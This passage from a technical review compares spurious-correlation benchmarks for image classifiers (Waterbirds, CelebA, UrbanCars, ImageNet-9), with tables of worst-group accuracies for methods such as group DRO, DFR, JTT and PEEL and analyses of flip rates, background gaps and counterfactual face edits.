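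In this setting, group DRO beat ERM by 10 points in one of the two papers and lost by 6 in the other, but scores vary by several points between runs, so it is unclear which method is better. Heavier data augmentation, which alters and mixes the training images, lowered ERM's score from 33.4% to 15.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiment. They suspect that it strengthened the network's bias towards backgrounds, but they did not test this.

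The successful methods use outside information about which part of the image matters. SupER, from Liu and colleagues, uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to find the regions associated with a word such as "bird". It then trains a classifier to use features from those regions. CLIP is useful as a guide even though it scored only 31.5% on the worst group when Roder and Schweighofer had it classify the birds directly.

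AutoBackSwap, from Roder and Schweighofer, creates the missing examples. They mark the bird on a coarse grid in 287 images and train a small detector on them. The detector separates bird from background in the rest of the training set, a second network fills the holes where the birds were, and the program pastes the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour instead lowers accuracy by only about 2 points, but it drops sharply if the rough masks cut off parts of the bird.

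This method has an advantage on Waterbirds because its training images are made much like the test images, by pasting birds onto random scenes. Roder and Schweighofer also tried it on Spawrious, which consists of computer-generated pictures of dogs in various landscapes. On the hardest version, where two breeds share each pair of backgrounds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%. The benefit therefore isn't confined to pasted birds, but it was much smaller on Spawrious than on Waterbirds.

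*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains the internal representations of vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, to depend less on the background. Its method, BAP, stays above 90% on Waterbirds-100% without minority-group annotations, with no noticeable decline from the standard version. A control model trained on the same data with class labels did better than BAP on the standard version in one comparison but got worse on Waterbirds-100%. A high score on the standard version is therefore weak evidence that a method would work without any mismatched examples.

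### Scores reported in 2025 and 2026

Recent results on the standard version are hard to rank, because the same established methods get different scores in different papers. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, and Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, provide two further sets of worst-group accuracies:

| Source | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | Source's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 64.9% | 87.2% | 89.7% | SupER: 84.4% |
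| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9% | 82.2% | 90.7% | AutoBackSwap: over 92.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2% | 89.9% | 92.9% | SAGE: 89.5% |
| Alavi | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% | PEEL: 94.0% with exact edits, 80.0% with generated edits |
| **Uses group labels?** | No | Yes, in training | Yes, to retrain the last layer | Not in training |

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists group DRO at 90.6%, which widens the range for that method to 82.2–90.6%. Beating a figure copied from another paper by two or three points is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

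Some of the variation probably comes from how researchers pick the final network. Sagawa and colleagues chose the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer, who report the lowest group DRO score in the table, used plain validation accuracy, and Alavi always used the network from the last epoch. The architecture matters too. Vilouras and colleagues got 86.8% from group DRO with a ResNet-50 and 79.6% with the smaller ResNet-18.

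Papers also disagree about what counts as using group labels. JTT ("just train twice") trains a network, finds the training images it gets wrong, and trains again with extra weight on those. Liu and colleagues list JTT among the methods that don't use group information. Alavi, like Luo and colleagues, lists it among the methods that use group labels, because it relies on a group-labelled validation set. JTT scores 86.4% in Liu and colleagues' table and 80.6% in Alavi's.

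SAGE uses no group labels in training or validation. Luo and colleagues cluster similar training images, fine-tune an image generator on them, and generate extra images for the rare clusters. They also generate a balanced set and use it to retrain the last layer, as in DFR. SAGE scores 89.5%, slightly above the 88.7% of the best earlier method they list under the same restriction and 3.4 points below DFR with real group labels.

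A method that uses no group labels can still receive a lot of help. PEEL edits images, measures which kinds of edit change the network's output, and retrains the network on images edited in those ways. It reached 94.0% when Alavi gave it exact background swaps. Anyone with a tool for making such swaps can produce as many waterbirds on land as they like, which is arguably more useful than knowing which 56 images already show one. With generated edits instead, PEEL's score fell to 80.0%, six points above ERM. Across Alavi's experiments, only 14–43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic checks had actually changed the type of background.

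Liu and colleagues suggest that some high scores reflect overfitting to the benchmark. They trained and tested an ERM network on the birds alone, with the backgrounds removed, and it reached 85.6% accuracy in the worst group. Several methods that use images with backgrounds score higher. Overfitting may explain this, but 85.6% isn't a true upper limit, because the bird-only network was still trained on far fewer waterbirds than landbirds, an imbalance that group DRO and DFR correct. Their ordinary ERM network misclassified 35% of its worst group, and the bird-only network still misclassified 14%, so backgrounds may not cause a sizeable part of ERM's error on Waterbirds.

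## CelebA: hair colour and gender in photographs that cannot be recombined

CelebA is a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs from the internet. Nobody paired hair colour with gender in these photographs the way the makers of Waterbirds paired birds with backgrounds. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that paid adults labelled the faces for 40 attributes. Sagawa and colleagues turned two of these labels into a group benchmark. The network has to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is the annotated gender.

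Both labels are coarse. Sagawa and colleagues call the second hair class "dark", but it contains every face without the blond label, which can include people with grey hair, a hat or no hair. The gender label records how a face looked to an annotator, so the audit *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) uses the terms "male-perceived" and "female-perceived" faces.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the group sizes in the training set:

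| Group | Training photographs | Share of training | Share of that gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 75.8% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 98.0% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| **Total** | 162,770 | 100% | |

Unlike the background in Waterbirds, gender is useless here as a predictor on its own. Calling every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for calling everyone non-blond. Gender helps only in combination with the hair, mainly as a reason to doubt that a man is blond. *Just Train Twice* (2021), the paper that introduced JTT, counts non-blond women as a second minority group because they also go against the correlation, but they are the largest of the four groups, so in practice the only small group is blond men.

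### Scores from 2019 to 2026

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 under the same three kinds of setting as on Waterbirds:

| Setting | Method | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (50 epochs) | ERM | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Standard (50 epochs) | Group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping (1 epoch) | ERM | 94.6% | 25.0% |
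| Early stopping (1 epoch) | Group DRO | 91.8% | 88.3% |

After standard training, when both methods had fitted nearly every training photograph, group DRO did no better than ERM, whereas it had gained 17 points on Waterbirds. On CelebA it beat ERM by 49 points with a strong penalty and by 63 with early stopping.

The worst-group scores are based on few photographs. *HSFM* reports that the test set has 2,480 blond women and only 180 blond men, so 41.1% means 74 correct answers, and the difference between 86.7% and 88.3% is three photographs. Sagawa and colleagues could not balance this test set as they had balanced the one for Waterbirds, because they had no way to produce more photographs of blond men.

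ERM's score also depends heavily on the training settings. In a wider search over penalties and stopping points, Sagawa and colleagues got 47.8% from ERM, 83.3% from sampling the four groups equally often and 88.9% from group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random settings per method and got 79.7% from ERM and 86.9% from group DRO, a gap of 7 points instead of 41. Their best ERM runs used the same penalty as Sagawa and colleagues' strong-penalty runs but a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain part of the difference. Both teams picked the final network by worst-group accuracy on validation images.

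In 2026, Luo and colleagues listed these scores alongside those of SAGE, their method based on generated images:

| Method | Group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| JTT | None | 40.6% | 88.0% |
| JTT | Validation | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| SAGE | None | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| DFR | Validation | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 88.9% | 93.9% |

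*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports 89.3% for group DRO, which is higher than the 2019 figure by less than one photograph would change the score. The best methods' scores have therefore hardly changed in seven years, and the more interesting progress is in reducing the labelling a method needs. Without group-labelled validation images to select the network, JTT loses 40 points and all its advantage over ERM. Selection is unreliable even with those labels, because the validation set contains only 182 blond men. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found model selection unreliable for the same reason.

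### A rare class or a rare combination?

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, identify two problems in the data. Non-blond faces are 5.7 times as common as blond ones, and blond men are rare even among blond people. Either problem could make a network fail on blond men, but only the second involves gender.

The group counts show how the two differ. Let $x$ be the appearance of the hair and $g$ the gender, and assume that blond hair looks the same on men and women. The odds that a person is blond are then

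$$\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid x,g)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid x,g)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{blond})}{P(x\mid\text{not blond})}\times\frac{n_{\text{blond},g}}{n_{\text{not blond},g}}$$

where the last factor is the ratio of the two group sizes for that gender. A classifier that ignores gender uses 1 to 5.7 for everyone. It calls a person blond when the hair is at least 5.7 times as typical of blond people as of others. A classifier that uses gender needs a factor of only 3.1 for a woman but 48 for a man. The first kind leans towards the common class and should miss equal shares of blond men and blond women. The second should miss many more of the men.

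Measured scores can distinguish these patterns. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, report that ERM scored 44.9% on the worst group, 95.3% on average when groups were weighted by their training shares, and 81.2% when all four groups were weighted equally. If the worst group was blond men, these scores imply about 84–85% for blond women and at least 95% for each non-blond group.

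The table compares this with a simple model in which each photograph has one number for how blond the hair looks. The numbers in each class follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread. Only the distance between the curves can be adjusted, and setting it to 2.8 standard deviations makes the classifier that uses gender match the measured score for blond women.

| Classifier | Blond women | Blond men | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Average |
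|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not blond" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 85.1% |
| Leans towards the common class, ignores gender | 79% | 79% | 98% | 98% | 95.1% |
| Leans by a different amount for each gender | 84.5% | 52% | 97% | Over 99% | 95.8% |
| ERM, from Wei and colleagues' scores | 84–85% | 44.9% | At least 95% | At least 95% | 95.3% |

The rarity of blond hair can explain why blond women score lower than the non-blond groups, but not why blond women and blond men differ by about 40 points. The classifier that uses gender comes much closer to explaining that gap. Its average accuracy is only 0.7 points higher than that of the classifier that ignores gender, and this gain is the only reason ERM favours using gender or something that goes with it.

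The model still overestimates the score for blond men by 7 points, and the assumption that hair looks the same on men and women may be wrong. If short hair shows less colour, or if annotators labelled darker hair as blond on men, even a network that did not use gender would do worse on blond men.

Wei and colleagues also multiplied the trained network's score for one class by a constant, which they tuned on group-labelled validation images. This changes how readily the network predicts "blond" but not what it has learned. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 79.4%, and average accuracy fell to 90.7%. A general tendency to underpredict "blond" could explain this gain, but so could the use of gender. In the simple model, the best constant for a classifier that uses gender raises its worst-group accuracy from 52% to 83% and lowers its average to 91%, which is nearly the same result. That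 classifier still uses gender after the change, and the lower threshold lets it recognise more blond men but also makes it mislabel many non-blond women as blond.

On Waterbirds, the same adjustment raised worst-group accuracy only from 70.7% to 77.1%. This is probably because Waterbirds has two minority groups with opposite errors, so a constant that helps waterbirds on land hurts landbirds on water.

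Changing the training data separates the explanations more directly. Idrissi and colleagues sampled blond and non-blond faces equally often, without using gender, and got 82.9%, compared with 84.3% when they sampled all four groups equally. Balancing the classes leaves the gender correlation in place, so a large difference would have pointed to gender. But both scores vary by about two points between runs, and the ERM baseline already reached 79.7%, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. *HSFM* uses a reduced version of CelebA with 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men and 100 faces in each of the other two groups. The classes are equally common in this version, unlike in the full dataset, so a failure on blond men can't come from a shortage of blond people. Gender agrees with hair colour in 98% of the training photographs.

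### What else changes with gender

Even a clear accuracy gap between blond women and blond men doesn't show which cue the classifier uses. The two groups of photographs may also differ in hair, age, lighting and make-up, and nobody can photograph the same celebrity as a different gender while keeping these fixed.

Some CelebA attributes almost always occur together. According to *SwordBench* (2026), 99.96% of the training faces labelled as having a moustache are also labelled male, as are 99.91% of those with stubble. Lipstick appears on 47% of the faces, and 99.91% of those have the "no beard" label. A network could respond to any of these features, or to hair length, and produce much the same group scores.

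Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO with lipstick labels instead of gender labels, along with labels for four distracting attributes such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO can therefore help someone who has only a rough idea of the misleading cue. The result also means that an improvement from training on gender groups is weak evidence that the network had been using gender itself.

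Balancing the four groups also changes the links between attributes. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) found the largest increase between the hair-colour label and the "black hair" label, with smaller changes for baldness, bushy eyebrows and hats. The paper describes the first change as harmless because black hair has little correlation with gender. Networks trained on the balanced data still encoded gender internally, but this alone does not show that they used it to predict hair colour.

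### Editing faces to supply the missing control

Because the photographs cannot be recombined, researchers use image editors to change one attribute of a face. They then measure the *flip rate*, the share of images whose predicted label changes when one cue is exchanged and the rest of the image is kept. Keeping the rest unchanged is difficult. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) warned that the editors then available had learned from biased celebrity photographs and did not change one attribute in isolation.

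*Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) examined the reverse task, predicting gender. Adding blond hair to a man's photograph was enough to confuse the network. After the researchers removed all blond women from the training data, the influence of hair colour became less evident, as one would expect if the network had learned it from the dataset. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) tested whether people could spot edited faces. On average, they picked the edited face in 5.15 of 10 pairs, about the rate of guessing. But the other face in each pair was the generator's reconstruction, not the original photograph, so the edits could still have differed from real photographs.

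Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct control for the hair-colour task in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* They told an image editor to turn the woman into a man, or the reverse, in 720 test photographs divided equally among the four groups. Five people then checked whether features such as the jawline, facial hair and hairline had changed correctly and the rest had stayed the same, and only 230 edits passed. A second panel judged that about 96% of those showed the intended gender, and that hair colour and smile were unchanged at about the same rate.

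Jung and colleagues edited hair length separately, and compared an ordinary network with two that they had trained on edited faces. The last column of the table gives the largest difference between men and women with the same true hair colour in how often the network answered "blond":

| Training | Accuracy | Flip rate, gender edited | Flip rate, hair length edited | Largest gap between men and women |
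|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
| Same answer before and after a gender edit | 94.1% | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

The ordinary network's 47-point gap must be between blond women and blond men, since a gap that large among non-blond faces would put its accuracy below 95.5%. The edited features seem to explain only part of the gap. If about half the surviving photographs show blond people, the flip rate among them would be about 20% even if every flip occurred there, and it would have to be 47% to explain the whole gap.

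The second row supports the same conclusion. Training the network to ignore gender edits nearly eliminated the flips, but the gap grew slightly and the network became more sensitive to hair length. Jung and colleagues conclude that it had switched to another feature correlated with gender. Their own method, in the third row, trains a new network to reproduce the average of an ordinary network's internal features for a face and its edited version. The ordinary network depends less on hair length than the one in the second row, and the new network inherits this lower dependence. The gap fell to 13 points, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

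Hair length is hard to test, however, because longer hair fills more of the picture and so gives more evidence of its colour. A network that used only hair colour might also change its answer when an editor shortens the hair, so some of the 15.3% could reflect this instead of a shortcut.

The control also has the least data for blond men, the group that matters most. The panel rejected 80% of the edits that started from a man, compared with 57% of those that started from a woman. If it rejected edits of blond and non-blond men equally often, only about 36 edits of blond men remain. The editor also tended to remove make-up when it changed a woman into a man, and the panel's guidelines allowed this, so these edits often changed more than gender.

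Better editors may not remove this difficulty. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compared two methods on adding a beard to women's faces, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. One succeeded in 75% of cases, as judged by a classifier, but the facial hair it added looked artificial. The other had learned which attributes occur together in CelebA and succeeded in only 1.3%. Blond men are less rare than bearded women, but an editor trained on CelebA may still fail to produce the combinations that the control requires.

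## UrbanCars: two misleading cues at once

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) to study classifiers that can rely on more than one shortcut. Unlike CelebA, it consists of pasted images, so any combination of features is possible, and it has two planted spurious features instead of one.

### Eight groups and three gaps

Each image shows a car in the middle of a scene, with a smaller object to its right. The classifier has to tell urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) from country cars (such as trucks and vans). Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest and field roads. The smaller object is also either urban, such as a fire hydrant or stop sign, or country, such as a cow or horse.

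In the training set, 95% of the cars have a matching background and 95% have a matching object. The two are independent, so both match in 90.25% of the images (0.95 × 0.95). With 4,000 cars of each kind, that gives these eight groups:

| What conflicts with the car | Urban car | Country car | Training images in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Urban background, urban object | Country background, country object | 3,610 |
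| Background | Country background, urban object | Urban background, country object | 190 |
| Object | Urban background, country object | Country background, urban object | 190 |
| Both | Country background, country object | Urban background, urban object | 10 |

The two kinds of car are equally common, so a rare class can't explain a failure here, though it might on Waterbirds or CelebA. The test set has the same number of images from each of the eight groups.

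Worst-group accuracy usually comes from one of the two groups where both cues conflict with the label, so it doesn't show how much each cue matters. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps. Each gap is the accuracy on one kind of conflicting image minus in-distribution accuracy, which averages the group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training set. The *background gap* uses images where only the background conflicts, the *object gap* uses images where only the object conflicts, and the *joint gap* uses images where both do. The ideal gap is zero, and more negative gaps are worse.

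### Why two conflicting cues do more damage than one

In 2026, Alavi rebuilt the dataset and trained a ResNet-50 on it with ERM. In-distribution accuracy was 98.5%, the background gap was −8.3 points and the object gap −10.1. The joint gap was −61.4 points, whereas it would have been −18.4 if the two effects added up. Worst-group accuracy was 20.0%.

The reason is probably that the network adds up evidence and then gives a yes-or-no answer. In a simplified model that Alavi analyses, each cue adds to a total score if it points to the correct label and subtracts from it otherwise. The answer is correct if the total is positive. For a cue that is right with probability $p$ and errs independently of the others, the best size for its score is

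$$s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The background and the object are each right 95% of the time, which gives 2.94. Suppose that the network could recognise the car alone with 98% accuracy, which gives 3.89. For an image in which the car is clear, the totals are:

| What conflicts | Car | Background | Object | Total | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3.89 | +2.94 | +2.94 | 9.77 | 99.6% |
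| Background | +3.89 | −2.94 | +2.94 | 3.89 | 90.2% |
| Object | +3.89 | +2.94 | −2.94 | 3.89 | 88.4% |
| Both | +3.89 | −2.94 | −2.94 | −1.99 | 37.1% |

The measured accuracies follow from the gaps. If only the background or only the object is misleading, the two cues cancel out and the network relies on the car, but if both are misleading, together they outweigh the car. This is also the best policy on the training data. When the background and object agree there, they are right 99.7% of the time, so a network should overrule them only if it can recognise cars more reliably than that.

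The example gives all-or-nothing answers, whereas real cars vary in how easy they are to recognise. A slightly better model lets the car's score vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Fitted to the first three rows, it gives the car an average score of 1.24, the background 0.70 and the object 0.75. It predicts 42% accuracy when both the background and the object conflict with the car, fairly close to the measured 37.1%. A logistic curve, which has heavier tails, predicts 20%, so adding up the evidence from each cue explains the sudden drop but not its exact size.

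Alavi tested the additive idea more directly on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues, such as a coloured tint and a border. The effects of swapping one cue at a time explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy among groups with several conflicting cues.

The same pattern appears in Li and colleagues' original results, with gaps of −15.3, −11.2 and −69.2 points. As on the other benchmarks, worst-group accuracy varies a lot between set-ups. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) report 47.7% for ERM, averaged over two types of network, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

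### Exchanging one cue in the same image

Because a gap compares different cars, differences between the cars could explain it. The flip rate avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same image. Alavi stored the car, background and object as separate layers, so swapping one left the other two unchanged. Swapping the background changed 22.9% of the ERM network's predictions, and swapping the object changed 18.0%.

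Both flip rates are at least about twice the corresponding gaps. One reason is that a flip rate counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, whereas a gap counts only the net loss. Another is that the single-cue gaps come only from images where the other cue matches the car. A flip rate over the whole test set also includes images where the other cue conflicts with the car, and predictions on those images change much more easily.

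The flip rates may even be too low. The group accuracies imply that at least 30% of predictions would have changed if every swap had replaced an urban background with a country one or the reverse. Alavi's Waterbirds swaps pick the new background's type at random, so about half of them keep the old type. If the UrbanCars swaps work the same way, the minimum falls to about 15%, which fits the measured 22.9%. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often the swaps changed the background's type.

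The object has the larger gap, but the background has the higher flip rate. Perhaps replacing an alley with a gas station changes so much of the picture that some answers flip even though the type of background stays the same.

Flip rates can also miss a cue. In the worked example, swapping the background of a fully matching image lowers the total from 9.77 to 3.89, a large drop that doesn't change the answer. When Alavi planted eight cues in the cat and dog pictures, a test based on changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, because the other seven cues usually kept the answer the same. A test based on changes in the network's score found all eight. Wang and Lu also use the score, treating a cue as evidence if removing it lowers the predicted label's score, whether or not the label changes.

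### Does fixing one shortcut strengthen another?

Li and colleagues named their paper after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They trained group DRO with labels for only one of the two cues, and the gap for the other cue more than doubled:

| Method | Cue labels used in training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
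| ERM | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| CutMix | None | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

Three other methods that use cue labels showed the same trade-off, as did JTT, which gives extra weight to the images a first network misclassifies. After one pass through the data, an ERM network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were roughly 71%. A first network stopped after one pass therefore misclassifies mostly images whose background conflicts with the label. With that network, JTT reduced the background gap but widened the object gap. Stopping after two passes had the opposite effect.

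A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean stronger reliance on the other cue, as Li and colleagues interpret it. Suppose training reduces the background's score in the worked example to zero and changes nothing else. When only the object conflicts, the total falls from 3.89 to 0.95, because the background no longer supports the correct class. The model will now misclassify images with a less recognisable car, so the object gap widens even though the object's score hasn't changed. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support.

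The joint gap helps to tell the two explanations apart. Relying less on the background should improve accuracy when both cues are misleading, and group DRO with background labels narrowed the joint gap. Fitting the bell-curve model to this network and to the ERM network from the same comparison suggests that the background's score fell from 0.76 to 0.31, while the object's rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. On that estimate, the object gap widened mostly because the background's support was lost.

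With CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, the background gap grew, but so did the joint gap, to −86.5 points. Lost support can't explain this, so the network must have relied more on the background, less on the car, or both.

Alavi's experiments provide a more direct check because they include flip rates. JTT lowered the object flip rate from 18.0% to 13.7%, so swapping the object changed fewer of the network's answers. Yet the object gap widened from −10.1 to −16.4 points, which would usually be read as greater dependence on the object.

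The trade-off isn't inevitable either. These are some of Alavi's other results:

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 95.0% | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 80.5% |
| DFR, labels for both cues | 94.2% | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 86.9% |
| ShortcutProbe, no cue labels | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |
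| PEEL, exact swaps of both cues | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% |

All four methods reduced all three gaps. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a comparison of bias-reduction methods, found that group DRO and two other methods did poorly on UrbanCars, and attributed this to their design for a single bias. But group DRO can handle two cues reasonably well if its groups cover both, as it did in tests by Li and colleagues and by Alavi.

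The evidence on *Sebra* (2025), which ranks training images by how strongly they follow a shortcut, is less clear. The paper reports a background gap of −6.5 points and an object gap of −7.8, both smaller than ERM's. Alavi reran its code and got −3.8 and −14.8, which looks like a trade-off between the two gaps. However, the object gap had a standard deviation of 8 points over three runs, so its difference from ERM's −10.1 could be chance.

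Another 2026 result that its authors describe as whac-a-mole probably has a different cause. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on features from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Its accuracy was 81.2% overall and 38.7% in the worst group, where both cues conflicted. They then applied PRISM, which uses a language model to guess the misleading cues and removes the corresponding information from the features. Worst-group accuracy fell to 3.2%, or to 17.7% when they gave PRISM the true cues.

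With PRISM, accuracy fell for both cues and overall. If PRISM had only shifted the classifier from one cue to the other, accuracy should have improved for at least one of them. Mertia and colleagues also suggest that such methods can remove information about the class itself, which fits these results better. Their own method uses no descriptions of the cues. It looks for pairs of images with different labels but similar features, and trains a transformation to push them apart. Of the pairs it selected, 94.8% shared a background type, an object type or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs with different labels. Their method raised worst-group accuracy to 81.2%.

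Adding a second cue can also make a network rely less on a more harmful one. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on photographs with informative backgrounds, watermarks or both. On altered test images, the models trained with both cues usually scored between the models trained with either cue alone. This compares training sets rather than groups, so it doesn't contradict the large joint gap on UrbanCars.

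### What a test with one labelled cue misses

The group DRO network trained with background labels is right on only 39.5% of images where both the background and the second object conflict with the car. A tester who didn't know about the object could miss this. If the object matched the car in 95% of test images, as in the training data, few images would have both conflicts. The network would score about 96% on images with matching backgrounds and 89% on those with conflicting ones, where ERM would score about 80%. The tester would reasonably conclude that the method had worked.

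To find the problem, the tester would have to suspect the object first, then label it or exchange it.

Li and colleagues found a natural example in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They also retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered backgrounds. This reduced its background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points, but the accuracy drop from the watermark barely changed, from 25.4 to 25.0 points. A test of backgrounds alone would have shown the small improvement but not the much larger drop caused by the watermark.

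## ImageNet-9: swapping backgrounds under a trained classifier

UrbanCars scores reflect cues that the designers deliberately put in the training set. ImageNet-9, the background-swap test that Xiao and colleagues built from ImageNet photographs, evaluates classifiers that are already trained, although some researchers also use it as a group benchmark.

### Nine classes and eight versions

The nine classes in ImageNet-9 are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each combines between 16 (fish) and 116 (dog) of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and together they cover 370. Xiao and colleagues merged classes because they needed photographs with a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), and ImageNet has too few of these to fill its original classes. ImageNet-9 has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class, and random guessing would be right 11% of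 the time.

The dataset comes in eight versions:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Hidden behind a black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Hidden behind a rectangle of tiled background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
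| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in a fixed order |

The two versions with rectangles use the bounding box to locate the object. For the others, Xiao and colleagues used GrabCut, an algorithm from 2004 that starts from the box and separates the object from its surroundings. GrabCut works without hand-drawn outlines, which ImageNet lacks, but its cut-outs are imperfect.

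To fill the hole left by removing an object, they took the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the photograph outside the object's box, repeated it until it covered the whole frame, and copied the matching part into the hole. They avoided filling holes with a neural network because it might have learned the associations they wanted to test. For example, it might add an insect to a flower with a piece missing. The three Mixed versions take their backgrounds from these filled pictures.

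Xiao and colleagues also checked the test images by hand. They removed cut-outs that missed the object or kept a lot of background. They also removed backgrounds that still showed an object of the class, for example because an annotator had drawn a box around only one of two dogs. They did not check the training images this way.

### The background gap

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand, two versions that show the same objects. (The UrbanCars measure with the same name compares different cars and is usually negative.) Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet and five trained only on the nine classes, using a larger training set with about four times as many images as the standard one:

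| Training data | Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MobileNet-v3 | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 15.7% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-b0 | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| ImageNet | Wide ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 20.7% |
| ImageNet | DPN-92 | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 20.6% |
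| Nine classes | AlexNet | 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 | 41.5% |
| Nine classes | ShuffleNet | 95.7% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 | 43.6% |
| Nine classes | ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 43.6% |
| Nine classes | Wide ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 | 45.1% |
| Nine classes | VGG16 | 97.6% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 | 45.7% |

The gaps are 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet-trained networks and 13 to 22 points for the nine-class networks, and they tend to be smaller for more accurate networks. All ten networks therefore use the background to some extent even when the object is visible. With 4,050 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of up to about 0.8 points, so the gaps of 12.6 and 13.0 are too close to tell apart.

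The table also shows why the comparison needs two sets of composites. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's accuracy falls 13.9 points from the original photographs to the same-class composites, even though the backgrounds still suit the class. It falls another 6.0 points with random backgrounds, and this second drop is the background gap. Comparing the random composites directly with the originals would have shown a drop of 19.9 points, more than three times the background gap.

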